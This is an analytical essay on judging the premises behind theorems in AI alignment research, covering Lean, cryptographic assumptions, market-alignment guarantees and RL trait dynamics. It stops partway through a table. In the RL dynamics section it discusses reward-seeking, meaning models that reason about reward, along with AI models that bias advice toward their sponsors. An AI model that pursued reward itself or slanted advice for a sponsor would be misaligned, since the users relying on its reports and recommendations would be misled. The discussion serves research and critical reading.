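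In *PaperAudit-Bench*, Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026) planted more than ten errors in each of 220 papers that conferences had chosen for talks. GPT-5 found 51.4% of the errors in the NeurIPS papers in a single reading. Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer, but it also raised fewer complaints that didn't match a planted error, and the two models were about equal on a score that combines both measures (41.4% for Gemini and 40.6% for GPT-5). GPT-5 found about 62% of the errors when it read the papers section by section with a summary of the whole paper.

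The models were also better at finding faulty logic and explicit inconsistencies than exaggeration, such as a claim that subtly overstates the evidence. Going from "under Assumption 1" to "we prove that language models are safe" is this kind of exaggeration. It may leave out a condition without introducing a false formula or a contradiction.

Neither benchmark can measure how well a model spots an unsupported premise already in the original paper, because both treat the original as correct. A model that pointed out such a premise would get no credit in FLAWS and would lose precision in PaperAudit-Bench. Tu and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that a complaint that matches no planted error is not necessarily wrong. A fair test would need papers with a premise that later experiments refuted, and models that had not read about those experiments.

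The instructions given to a model also matter. Xi and colleagues describe earlier work in which GPT-4 did badly at finding deliberate errors when asked to review a paper, and better when asked to look for errors. Models may also be better at identifying premises when asked for them specifically. None of these studies asked a model to list every assumption and the evidence for it, which is a different task from finding mistakes.

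*Use of an LLM as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues) reports on a GPT-4 assistant that authors could try before submitting to NeurIPS 2024. It read the whole paper and judged whether each of the 15 checklist answers was accurate. Authors submitted 234 papers to it, out of 17,491 that went to the conference. Of the 65 authors who answered a survey afterwards, 46 found it useful and 46 planned changes, though many complained that it was inaccurate or too strict. For more than half of the submissions, the assistant recommended changes to at least 12 of the 15 answers.

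A checklist assistant like this could well object to an answer that only repeats the question. But Goldberg and colleagues found that on 14 of the 15 questions they could raise the assistant's ratings by rewriting the checklist answers and leaving the paper unchanged. In real use, authors who came back for a second opinion often submitted much longer justifications, and some had also made substantive revisions to their papers. A longer justification may tell readers more about an assumption, but it does not make the assumption more likely to be true.

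### What a proof assistant certifies

A proof assistant such as Lean does not miss 40% of the errors in a proof. In Lean, the repaired Theorem 1 could look like this:

```lean
theorem safe_at_25 (score : ℕ → ℝ)
    (start : 40 ≤ score 0)
    (gain : ∀ n, score n < 90 → score n + 2 ≤ score (n + 1))
    (stay : ∀ n, 90 ≤ score n → 90 ≤ score (n + 1)) :
    90 ≤ score 25
```

The first line introduces `score`, a function that gives a number for every setting. The next three lines are the premises that the score starts at 40 or more, gains at least two points per step while it is below 90, and stays at 90 or above once it gets there. The last line is the conclusion, and Lean would accept a short proof of it by induction.

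Lean then certifies that any function with these three properties is at least 90 at setting 25. Nothing in the code connects `score` to a language model. To apply the theorem to a fourth model, the team must still show by measurement that `gain` holds for that model.

Lean also has a command that lists the axioms behind a proof, which helps find steps the author took for granted. It would not list `gain`, because `gain` is part of the theorem's statement. If the team had declared the gain of two points as an axiom instead, the command would list it, but Lean would accept the proof either way. Someone has to read the statement and decide whether its conditions are believable.

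Some mistakes in the statement make the proof easier. Suppose the team drops the words `score n < 90 →`, so that the score gains two points at every step, and adds the condition that no score exceeds 100. No function can meet both conditions, since a score that starts at 40 would pass 100 by setting 31. Anything follows from contradictory premises, so Lean would accept a proof that the model is safe at setting 1, or that it is unsafe there, and either theorem would be true but apply to no function.

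Lean also can't check whether a definition matches the ordinary meaning of its name. The team could define `Safe` as a score of at least 90 and prove that the model is `Safe` at setting 25. The same proof would work if they renamed the property `Blue`, because it depends only on the inequality, not on the ordinary meaning that readers attach to the word "safe".

Formal proofs would still help alignment research. Lean would have rejected the elasticity proof at the step that drops a term, and the steering proof at the missing factor of two. It would have accepted the assumptions of a Pareto distribution and a margin between good and bad answers. A reviewer with a checked proof could skip the derivation and focus on the statement, which is usually much shorter. But authors may write "formally verified" in the abstract, and readers may think the premises were verified too.

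### Correcting the record

If a paper's premise is found to be false after publication, there is often no official place to record this. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest machine-learning conferences, unlike journals, have no editors who can later withdraw a paper or attach a correction to it. Critics therefore use blog posts, social media and little-read journals. One published critique of a famous paper on adversarial examples has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticises. Another researcher found that a new training method had been compared with a badly tuned rival, but reported this only on Twitter because the field would not have valued a publication about it. Schaeffer and colleagues also know of no one who has checked how the correct divergence for best-of-n changes the earlier results.

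Informal criticism can work well, as when a commenter on the prompting theorem corrected Rohin Shah's counterexample and Shah agreed. But nobody has to check informal criticism, and an unfair accusation can harm a researcher who did nothing wrong. Researchers who published a flawed paper can also dismiss a valid criticism by noting that their paper passed peer review and the criticism didn't.

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, with the same prestige and kind of reviewing as other papers. Criticized researchers would take part in the review. They chose the name over "Reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and technically correct while the story around it is misleading, citing model collapse as an example. They see little hope of preventing such papers through better reviewing. NeurIPS alone received more than 27,000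 submissions in 2025, and finding and demonstrating a deep flaw often takes longer than the few weeks reviewers get.

NeurIPS accepted this proposal for its 2025 position-paper track. In 2026 it adopted something narrower, making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 as a small community experiment, an official track. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) describes this as the first dedicated venue for such work at a major machine-learning conference. NeurIPS welcomes failed reproductions as much as successful ones, along with studies that test a published claim on new data or new models. A team that measured the gain per step in a fourth model could submit its results there.

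NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) sets fairly restrictive conditions for the track, which it describes as an experiment. TMLR must accept a paper first. The authors can then present it at the conference in Sydney in December 2026, but it does not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. The work being reproduced must date from 2025 or later, which rules out the DPO paper and both versions of the prompting theorem. Reproducibility must also be the central focus, so a paper that only reports a mistake in a proof, or an assumption stronger than the theorem, would probably not qualify.

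Such a critic could submit to the main NeurIPS conference, which introduced guidelines for a "Negative Results" type of paper. The finding must run counter to a widely held belief, and a report that something did not work is not enough. For example, NeurIPS considers the fact that a linear classifier cannot separate classes with a nonlinear boundary to be rigorous and important but not original enough. A team that trained a fourth model and saw its score level off at 75 would have refuted Assumption 1, but reviewers who had never believed the assumption could reject the paper as unsurprising.

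## When stating an observation formally is good practice

Wolf and colleagues' guarantee for steering depends on a doubtful premise, but they stated that premise clearly enough to show what would refute it. They wrote the margin between good and bad answers as an inequality that every pair of answers must satisfy, so a single request on which steering favors a bad answer over a good one is a counterexample. If they had written only that steering "tends to separate" good answers from bad ones, no single failure would have refuted the claim.

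A derivation also shows which premises a conclusion depends on. The factor of k in the elasticity theorem depends on a joint fit to all the data but not on the Pareto distribution, so a researcher who doubts that factor can directly test whether fine-tuned models behave like a joint fit.

A theorem can also give a number before anyone measures it. With 5% of the labels flipped, the data favour the preferred response by odds of 19 to 1, so DPO's log-ratio between preferred and rejected responses should settle at log(19)/β, or about 29 for a β of 0.1. If it settled at 60, a premise would have to be wrong, whereas the verbal claim that labelling errors limit how far DPO goes would be consistent with either result.

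### Hopes for theorems, and objections

Some alignment researchers want theorems because they hope for guarantees that still hold when systems become larger, receive unfamiliar inputs or come under attack. A theorem of the form "if X is true, this system is safe" is useful even when X is uncertain, as long as people have more confidence in X than they had in the system. If someone proved that a system is safe as long as Goldbach's conjecture holds (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), there would be a good case for running it even without a proof of the conjecture. A theorem can also be useful when its premises are slightly false. A proof that some software stays under human control in a world of Newtonian physics would be decent evidence about the real world, because quantum effects rarely change what a program does.

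The main objection is that the mathematics may leave out whatever matters most in practice. For example, theorists often simplify training by treating it as moving downhill in infinitely small steps, which always leads to the bottom of a bowl-shaped error curve. Real training takes steps of a finite size η, and if the bowl has curvature h, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. With a curvature of 10 and a step size of 0.25, this factor is −1.5, so the model overshoots further each time and is about 58 times as far from the bottom after ten steps as at the start.

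Defenders of theorems can reply that this is a reason to do the mathematics better. A derivation that includes the step size η gives the condition ηh < 2, which engineers can compare with measurements of the curvature h. Defenders recommend starting with simple theorems and weak premises, and testing those before building on them. Critics reply that researchers would do better to look for safe ways to experiment and learn from failures. The value of theory therefore depends partly on how many attempts people will get.

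Adam Shimi's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (Conjecture, 2022) lists six assumptions that scientists and engineers often make without noticing. One is that they can try again after a failure, which may not be true with a very powerful AI system. Another is that a system's average behaviour today is a good guide to its future behaviour. Shimi objects that strong optimisation makes improbable outcomes probable. This is also a reason to distrust an average when someone is searching for the exceptions.

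Shimi doesn't ask anyone to give up these assumptions and welcomes arguments that one of them holds, but thinks it is a mistake never to consider them. Shimi also warns against assuming a limit on an AI system's abilities merely because it makes a proof possible, and calls the belief that such a limit will hold "not an argument, just a wish". Researchers can justify a limit by finding evidence for it or by enforcing it. For instance, if a proof assumes that attackers send at most 1,000 words, a company can enforce this by having its software reject longer messages.

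### How cryptographers live with unproved premises

Most of modern cryptography depends on the unproven assumption that certain calculations take too long to be practical. As Naor explains in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), a security proof shows that either the system is secure or a particular assumption is false. The proof also needs a definition of what the attacker can do and what counts as breaking the system.

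One such assumption is that factoring is hard. Pick two random primes p and q, each n bits long, and publish only their product N. The assumption is that every algorithm A that runs for at most a time t satisfies

$$\Pr\big[A(N)=(p,q)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

Because the numbers n, t and ε are explicit, anyone who doubts the assumption knows how large the primes are, how long an attack may take and how often it has to succeed.

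Naor wants assumptions that people can refute through a public challenge. Anyone can check posted factors by multiplying them, but a challenge to factor just one value of N can miss a real weakness. Suppose ε is one in a million, and two in every million products are easy to factor. The assumption is then false, but a single random challenge would almost certainly be hard. If people could choose from a million products, at least one would be easy about 86% of the time, and a larger set would bring this close to certainty. Naor describes such a set with a short formula, so nobody has to publish millions of numbers.

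Naor sorts assumptions by how much work it takes to check a refutation:

| Class | What checking a refutation takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiently falsifiable | A short challenge and a quick check | Factoring is hard |
| Falsifiable | More work as ε gets smaller | The RSA problem, finding roots modulo N, is hard |
| Somewhat falsifiable | Possibly running the attacker's own program | A variant of RSA in which the attacker first sees many solved examples |
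| None of these | No clear test | Anyone who can produce a certain pair of numbers must "know" the secret exponent behind them |

The last assumption is hard to refute because a critic would need a program that produces such pairs and would also have to show that no other program could extract the exponent from it.

Premises about language models also vary in how easily they can be tested. The steering margin would be near the top of the table, because a critic can publish a single request that anyone with the model can check. The theorem about hostile prompts assumes a badly behaved component with some weight α above zero. This premise belongs near the bottom, because no measurement can rule out an arbitrarily small weight. A claim that the badly behaved copy of Llama 2 had a weight of at least one in a million would have been much easier to test, and Wolf and colleagues' own measurements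 would have refuted it.

Naor also worries about circularity. He imagines a cryptographer presenting a new signature scheme whose security follows from an assumption about its components, and a colleague who suspects that the assumption merely restates that the scheme is secure. Naor considers a security proof interesting if it starts from an efficiently falsifiable assumption and reaches a claim that apparently isn't efficiently falsifiable. Other cryptographers have since proposed relying only on assumptions that don't depend on the scheme being proved secure. Assumption 1 in the invented paper does badly by this standard, because its claim of a gain of two points per step up to a score of 90 is almost the same as Theorem 1.

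Many published cryptographic schemes rely on contrived assumptions. Koblitz and Menezes (2010) write in *The brave new world of bodacious assumptions in cryptography* that newcomers expect security proofs to rest on a few natural, extensively studied problems, but instead find "a menagerie of ornate and bizarre mathematical problems".

The phrase "provably secure" can also mislead when the assumption is true. A proof that nobody can undo an encryption doesn't show that the encrypted message reveals nothing. In *breaking provably secure systems*, the computer scientist Richard Lipton (2010) recalls finding such a weakness in a scheme by Ron Rivest and colleagues for playing poker without physical cards. The encryption preserved whether a number was a square in modular arithmetic. The squares modulo 11 are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9. If a player encrypts card 4 by cubing it, the result is 64, which leaves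 a remainder of 9 when divided by 11, another square. Card 2, which is not a square, becomes 8, which is also not a square.

With realistically large numbers, an opponent could not work out which card was which, but could still tell the squares from the rest. According to Richard Lipton, this was enough for the dealer to control who got the aces. Rivest quickly sent a fix that stopped the dealer, but the other player could still learn a few bits about the dealer's hand, enough to win in the long run. Conjecture's post mentions attackers who avoid the mathematics altogether by exploiting how much power a processor uses, which a formal model of the system normally leaves out.

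### Where the comparison fails

Cryptographers trust that factoring large numbers is hard largely because many skilled people have tried to find a fast method and failed. Many systems depend on this assumption, so each failed attack on it is evidence for the security of all of them. Most theorems about trained models, by contrast, have premises that other theorems don't share. For example, only the elasticity paper needs its Pareto assumption, and few people have a reason to spend years attacking it. If such a premise is still unrefuted after a year, that may be only because nobody tried to refute it.

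The Bradley–Terry model is an exception, since many papers share it. Researchers have shown that it doesn't describe people exactly, but developers still use it because the resulting models are often good, which is reasonable for an approximation. A cryptographer would be less comfortable with an assumption known to fail in some cases, since attackers would look for those cases.

Cryptographers also choose the distribution their assumption covers. The software picks the primes at random, so an average-case claim about random primes covers normal use. A company that deploys a language model cannot choose its users' requests. If a steering vector works on 99% of random requests, an attacker can keep sending requests from the other 1%.

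Finally, the factoring assumption for a given n, t and ε keeps the same meaning over time, while a premise about "language models" changes meaning whenever developers change the architecture or training. Measurements on Llama 2 remain true of Llama 2, but researchers have to repeat them on a newer model before they support a theorem about it.

### Competition between misaligned models

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) handle an uncertain premise much better than most papers in the earlier sections. They ask whether a person who consults several misaligned AI models can do as well as with one perfectly aligned model. Their answer depends on an assumption, *approximate market alignment*, which they state as Definition 1 and describe as "central to our results".

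Let u(a, y) be the user's utility, from 0 to 1, if the user takes action a and the true state of the world is y. Let U<sub>i</sub>(a, y) be the utility of AI provider i. The assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' utilities, with weights w<sub>i</sub> that are never negative, comes within ε of the user's utility after adding a constant c:

$$\left|\sum_i w_i\,U_i(a,y)+c-u(a,y)\right|\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every } a \text{ and } y$$

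This is a worst-case condition on the market as a whole, and it doesn't require any single provider to be well aligned. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults medical models sponsored by drug companies. Each model's objective includes the patient's recovery but also favours its sponsor's drug.

Suppose there are two drugs, and each model adds 0.15 to the value of its sponsor's drug and subtracts 0.15 from the other's. The biases cancel in the average, so ε is zero. Now add a third drug whose maker sponsors no model, and suppose both models subtract 0.15 from its value. The average undervalues this drug by 0.15 compared with the other two. The best constant is halfway between the two errors, which leaves an ε of 0.075.

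Their first theorem states that the user's expected utility is at most 2ε below what a single perfectly aligned model would provide. In the example with three drugs, the doctor therefore loses at most 0.15. The theorem is about a *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which no provider could gain by changing its model alone, and the proof is short:

1. Suppose one provider switched to the model that a perfectly aligned provider would offer. The user could ignore all the others, so the user would do at least as well as with that model alone.
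2. By another assumption, the user's resulting choices would be the same whichever provider switched. This holds if an aligned model could teach the user the best action, since the user would then take that action whoever recommended it.
3. In equilibrium, no provider would gain from switching. Every provider therefore does at least as well in equilibrium as it would after the switch, and so does their weighted average.
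4. The weighted average differs from the user's utility by at most ε, apart from the constant. Replacing one with the other costs at most ε in equilibrium and at most ε after the switch, or 2ε altogether.

The proof shows that the second assumption is needed to average the comparisons in step 3, because without it each provider's switch could lead to a different outcome. It also shows that the weights must not be negative, because a negative weight would reverse a provider's inequality.

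The error term makes the result useful when the main premise is only nearly true. A reader who thinks ε is 0.02 gets a maximum loss of 0.04, but an estimate of 0.5 gives a maximum loss of 1, which guarantees nothing when loss is measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

Collina and colleagues also test the premise. In one experiment, a language model with a hand-written prompt stands in for the human and judges 1,000 scenarios from ETHICS, a dataset of moral questions. Up to 100 rephrased versions of the prompt stand in for the AI providers. A second experiment uses average human ratings of films as the human's utility, again with 100 versions of a prompt as the providers. A third uses OpinionQA, a collection of survey answers from real people and from language models. In all three, the best weighted average of the models was substantially closer to the human than any single model.

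On the data used to choose the weights, the best weighted average was certain to do at least as well as the best single model, because giving that model all the weight is one possible average. The size of the improvement is the informative part of the result. The first experiment is also rather favourable to the premise, because rephrasings of one prompt are likely to differ from the original in fairly random ways, and random errors tend to cancel. If each provider's error is independent with a typical size of 0.2, the average of 100 providers has a typical error of 0.02. With six, the number of companies that Collina and colleagues name as examples, it is about 0.08.

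A weighted average cannot remove a bias that all providers share. Every company may want its users to keep paying, for instance. The survey data provide the most realistic test because the human answers are real, but a model's answers to a survey may differ from what its maker wants users to do. None of the three tests can measure ε for every possible action and state of the world.

In a final experiment, Collina and colleagues computed equilibria for a simpler version of their game. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicted, which the theorem already implies for any game that meets its premises. The experiment added the finding that the user sometimes did substantially better, so the bound can be pessimistic. These results don't show whether real AI companies are near an equilibrium, or whether users understand the models well enough to respond in the best way.

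The abstract states the main condition in the same sentence as the result. For another version of the game, in which the user tries all the models before picking one, the abstract describes the guarantee as needing no "additional distributional assumptions". The word "additional" makes this accurate, since the guarantee still requires market alignment. The heading of the section on that game, "Assumption Free Guarantees", is inaccurate because it leaves out that requirement.

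### How traits spread during training

Reinforcement learning can make a trait such as flattery more common even if developers never meant to reward it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures behind such changes. The researchers intend it as common ground for testing the qualitative arguments that dominate the subject, and they report verifying it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines. Apollo Research notes that the broader judgments about AI risk are those of its own authors and not necessarily those of their co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, so a reader can accept the measurements without accepting the research agenda.

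A closely related study, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), shows how mathematics of this sort can work. It uses the *Price equation*, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a trait. Let s(y) be 1 if response y has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let T be the share of responses that have it. If an update multiplies the probability of each response by w(y), then

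$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(w,s)$$

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if responses with the trait tend to gain probability. In this form, the equation is an identity. It follows from the definitions and no experiment could contradict it.

Predicting the change before it happens takes a further premise, for example that a response gains probability in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. If the constant of proportionality is η, a share p of responses have the trait, and they earn d more reward on average than the others, the change is

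$$\Delta T=\eta\,p\,(1-p)\,d$$

With η = 1 and d = 0.2, a trait that appears in 10% of responses rises by 1.8 percentage points in one update, while a trait that appears in 50% rises by 5 points. A trait that appears in no responses stays at zero.

*Trait Hitchhiking* first tests the Price equation on a small artificial model with a fixed list of prompts and actions. Reward depends on a hidden quality of each action, and the trait is correlated with that quality. The equation tracked the trait very closely at different starting frequencies and correlations. All the terms can be calculated exactly in a model this simple, so the agreement is mostly a check on the calculations. The study then estimates the same terms in small language models. This test is more informative because the premise about reward could easily fail in a neural network, where rewarding one response also changes the probability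 of similar ones.

*Physics of RL*, a post about what it calls a toy model, predicts that more diverse training tasks will make *reward-seeking* more likely, and it labels this prediction a hypothesis. A reward-seeking model reasons about reward and does not just behave in ways that happen to earn it. In the toy model, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at first, as long as training is diverse enough.

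A simple calculation shows why one might expect training in more environments to favor general strategies. Suppose training consists of 20 updates, and each doubles the weight of every strategy that earned reward. A trick that works in only one environment starts with a weight of 1 in 100, and a general strategy such as reward-seeking, which works in all of them, starts at 1 in 10,000. If there is one environment, both double 20 times and the trick still has 100 times the weight of the general strategy. If there are four environments with five updates each, the trick doubles only five times while the general strategy doubles 20 times, so the general strategy ends up with about 330 times the weight of the trick.

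The calculation assumes that both strategies earn the same reward and that learning a trick in one environment doesn't encourage tricks in the others. Either assumption could be false for a real model, but researchers can test the prediction directly by varying the number of environments while keeping the number of updates fixed.

### A steering theorem with an error term

The steering guarantee could have been written in the same way as the market result. Suppose the margin holds for a share q of requests, and steering raises the score of each of those to at least b. The score can't go below −1 on the rest, so the average satisfies

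$$\text{average score}\ \ge\ q\,b-(1-q)$$

If the margin held for every request and b were 0.9, the average would be at least 0.9. If it held for only two thirds of requests, roughly the share of inputs that moved in the right direction in Braun and colleagues' experiments, the bound would fall to about 0.27. The true share, q, might be even lower, because moving in the right direction is easier than meeting a fixed margin.

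This version does not guarantee anything about a particular request, so developers worried about attackers would need a stronger guarantee. But developers can estimate q on a random sample of their own traffic. The abstract could then state that steering improves average behaviour by a specific amount if the margin holds for a specific share of requests, and another team could check that share on a different model.

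## How to weigh a result that is formal in form and empirical in support

Readers who cannot test a premise themselves still have to decide how far to believe the theorem built on it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a rule for a similar decision. They had in mind scientific reports that put the chance of some catastrophe at, say, one in a billion. That figure is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and the chance of a hidden flaw in the argument may be far greater than one in a billion. Let q be the probability that the argument is sound, u the probability of the conclusion if it is, and v the probability of the conclusion if it is not. Then

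$$P(\text{conclusion})=q\,u+(1-q)\,v$$

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

A theorem's conclusion is certain if its argument is sound, so u is 1. Doubt about the argument can only lower an estimate of 1, whereas it raises a very low estimate like the one in the report.

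### A calculation with illustrative numbers

Suppose a reader gives a theorem's premise a probability of 0.3 and the validity of its proof a probability of 0.95. The reader also thinks the conclusion has a probability of 0.4 if the argument fails. If the premise and the proof are independent, the argument is sound with probability 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285, and

$$P(\text{conclusion})=0.285\times 1+0.715\times 0.4\approx 0.57$$

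Someone who checked only the proof might have said 0.95. The table shows the effect of changing one of the two judgments and keeping the 0.4.

| Probability of the premise | Probability that the proof is valid | Probability of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Doubling the probability of the premise adds 0.17, whereas making the proof certain adds only about 0.01.

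Ord and colleagues give a reason to treat the proof and the experiments as independent. They divide an argument into its background theory, its model of the particular case and its calculations, and point out that the calculations can be correct even if the theory or model is poor. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, an error that better arithmetic would not have fixed. The independence is only approximate, though, because a reader who finds a careless proof may also start to doubt the experiments.

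They also ask whether a model is *adequate*, meaning accurate enough for its purpose, rather than exactly correct. The 0.3 should therefore be the probability that the premise is close enough to the truth for the conclusion to hold. How close it must be depends on the theorem.

The hardest number to choose is 0.4, the probability that the conclusion is true if the argument fails. It matters a great deal in this example because the argument probably does fail. Changing it to 0.1 gives the conclusion a probability of 0.36, and changing it to 0.7 gives 0.79. So when the premise is doubtful, most of a reader's confidence in the conclusion has to come from evidence that does not depend on the theorem.

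A further argument for the same conclusion helps if it can be sound when the original one is not. If another theorem reached the conclusion from an unrelated premise and also had a 0.285 chance of being sound, the probability that both arguments fail would be 0.715², or 0.51, and the probability of the conclusion would rise to about 0.69. A new proof from the same premise would raise it only to 0.58. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for combining arguments in this way. Its arguments are that any black holes would decay, that stable ones would probably be unable to shed their charge, and that even stable, neutral ones would grow too slowly to matter, because faster growth would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

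Confidence estimates of this kind are not reliable to the second decimal place. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to assign probabilities to part of a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to deploy. That part had seven components, and 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each, assuming that the components are independent and all necessary to the argument. They doubted that anyone could justify such high figures, especially for judgments about the future, but found that trying to estimate them can improve the safety case. Multiplying even crude confidence estimates similarly helps a reader of theorems see which doubt to investigate.

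### Why a confirmed conclusion may not confirm the premise

Authors often test a theorem by measuring what it predicts. If the measurements agree, they support the premises but don't prove them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) describes this reasoning as "deduction-in-reverse", in which a hypothesis implies some evidence and the evidence then counts in the hypothesis's favour. How much it counts depends on what else would have produced the same evidence. *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the same encyclopedia, has a simple example. If we know only that someone spent $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2, we can't tell whether they bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples.

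Suppose the premise has a probability of 0.3, a rival explanation has a probability of 0.5, and the remaining 0.2 covers everything else. The premise and the rival both predict a certain curve with probability 0.9, while the other possibilities give it a probability of 0.1. If an experiment finds the curve, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{premise}\mid\text{curve})=\frac{0.9\times0.3}{0.9\times0.3+0.9\times0.5+0.1\times0.2}\approx0.36$$

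The successful experiment raised the probability of the premise from 0.30 to 0.36 and that of its rival from 0.50 to 0.61. Repeating the experiment would eliminate the other possibilities but leave the odds between these two at 3 to 5, so no number of repetitions could raise the probability of the premise above 0.375. The S-shaped curves in the steering experiments have this weakness.

A measurement changes the probability of a premise much more when the competing explanations predict different results. For example, if a result has a probability of 0.9 when the premise is true and 0.2 when it is false, observing it raises the premise's probability from 0.36 to 0.72.

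One can nearly always invent a rival hypothesis that fits the data so far. In an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, a raven is "blite" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is black, or if nobody does and it is white. Every black raven that anyone has seen so far fits both "all ravens are blite" and "all ravens are black". Few people would worry about blite ravens, but a training method that works up to some setting and then stops working is an ordinary possibility. In a passage quoted by the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Stuart Mill says that accounting for all the known phenomena is not enough to make a hypothesis probably true, since two conflicting hypotheses sometimes both account for them.

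A failed prediction is more decisive, because if the proof is valid and the conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false. But the failure may not show which one. When Uranus departed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory, gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune. They tried the same with Mercury and proposed a planet called Vulcan, but it does not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory. Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by testing each premise directly.

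### A procedure for reading a theorem

The first step is to rewrite the theorem as a single sentence of the form "if these things are true, then this follows". Abstracts usually omit the "if" clause, and the full sentence is often less surprising. For example, the theorem about hostile prompts becomes "if a model contains a component that behaves badly after every prompt, some prompt will make the model behave badly".

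The next step is to list every premise, including those in definitions and in phrases such as "under mild assumptions". The proof depends on all of them, so if one is false, it no longer supports the conclusion. In the DPO paper, for example, the premise that the network can produce any distribution is much easier to miss than the Bradley–Terry model. If a defined term also has an everyday meaning, its definition needs checking against that meaning, because readers will apply the conclusion in the everyday sense.

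The next step is to build the simplest example in which one premise is false and the others are true, and check whether the conclusion still holds. This shows which premises deserve the most scrutiny. In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), the economist Robert Solow called an assumption "crucial" if the conclusions are sensitive to it. He asked only that crucial assumptions be reasonably realistic, since all theory depends on assumptions that are "not quite true". In the steering theorem, the margin is crucial because a rare bad answer in the wrong place can reverse the result.

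According to Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, economists systematically rederive the same result from slightly different assumptions. Some assumptions describe the mechanism the model is about, some remove outside disturbances, and some only make the mathematics manageable. If a result disappears when an economist replaces an assumption of this last kind with another, it may be an artefact of the mathematics. Kuorikoski and colleagues argue that surviving such changes counts in a result's favour, but they do not regard it as straightforward empirical confirmation. Every version of the model may share the same false account of the mechanism.

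The next step is to compare the experiments with the premises that remain and check that the researchers measured the condition the proof uses. A paper can measure a different quantity and call it by the same name. For instance, the steering proof depends on the smallest gap between good and bad answers, but the experiment measured the gap between their averages.

The next step is to ask what follows if the premise holds only approximately. Premises about trained models or people are rarely exact, and the size of an error in a premise is a poor guide to the size of the resulting error in the conclusion. In the theorem about competing AI providers, the user loses at most 2ε when the premise is off by ε, which is about as good a bound as one could hope for.

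Skalse and Abate (2024) found a much worse case in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from what they do, so it needs a premise about how wants lead to actions. The usual premise includes a discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. They prove that if the assumed factor is wrong, however slightly, the inferred rewards can be almost unrelated to the true ones.

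The reason is that very different rewards can produce identical behaviour. Give each state s a number Φ(s), and suppose the researcher assumes a discount factor of 0.99. Adding

$$0.99\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from s to s′ then makes no difference to the behaviour the researcher expects, because what the agent gains on entering a state cancels against what it loses on leaving. The data therefore cannot rule this addition out. If the true factor is 0.98, the two parts no longer cancel. Each arrival in a state with Φ = 1,000 is worth an extra 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, which would swamp real rewards of around 1.

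The same premise contains another number, the "temperature", which describes how randomly people choose. A researcher can get the temperature completely wrong without changing the ranking of behaviours, because the error multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same positive constant. A reader could not tell from the size of the two errors which one would matter. Skalse and Abate add that excluding some reward functions in advance might avoid part of the problem, provided the true one is not excluded.

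The final step is to set the theorem aside and look at the remaining evidence, which is the basis for estimating how likely the conclusion is to be true even if the argument fails. Without its theorem, the elasticity paper has no claim to have proved anything about language models, but it still has its experiments on how quickly fine-tuning is undone.

### The safety-score theorem, step by step

The invented paper from the opening section can illustrate the whole procedure. Its repaired theorem, written as a conditional, is that if a model starts with a score of at least 40, gains at least two points per step until it reaches 90, and never drops below 90 afterwards, then it scores at least 90 at setting 25 and above. The paper's own version ends with "is safe" instead of a score, so it also needs Definition 1 as a premise.

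Two imaginary models that both start at 41 show which premises are crucial. The first gains 3 points in its first step, and each later gain is 4% smaller than the one before. The second gains 2.5 points per step up to setting 10, after which each gain is half the previous one. Both gain between two and three points at every setting the team tried, and both score about 66 at setting 10. The first reaches 89 at setting 25 and passes 90 one step later, so it breaks the premise with little effect on the conclusion. The second never reaches 69. It is therefore most important that the gains do not shrink sharply soon after setting 10, and less important that they stay at or above two points.

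The team measured ten gains in each of three models, and all 30 satisfy the condition. But the proof also uses the 15 steps from setting 10 to setting 25, which the team did not measure. The team has never had a model that scored 90, so it has no evidence about whether such a model is safe in use.

The gain premise can take an error term. Suppose each step adds at least 2 − ε points, where ε is between 0 and 2, and leave the other premises as they are. By setting 25, a model has either reached 90 already or made 25 such gains, so

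$$\text{score at setting }25\ \ge\ 40+25\,(2-\varepsilon)=90-25\,\varepsilon$$

The proof multiplies any error ε in the gain per step by 25. If ε is less than 2, a larger setting can make up for the error, and the model reaches 90 within 50/(2 − ε) steps, rounded up.

| Error ε in the gain per step | Guaranteed score at setting 25 | Setting that guarantees 90 |
|---|---|---|
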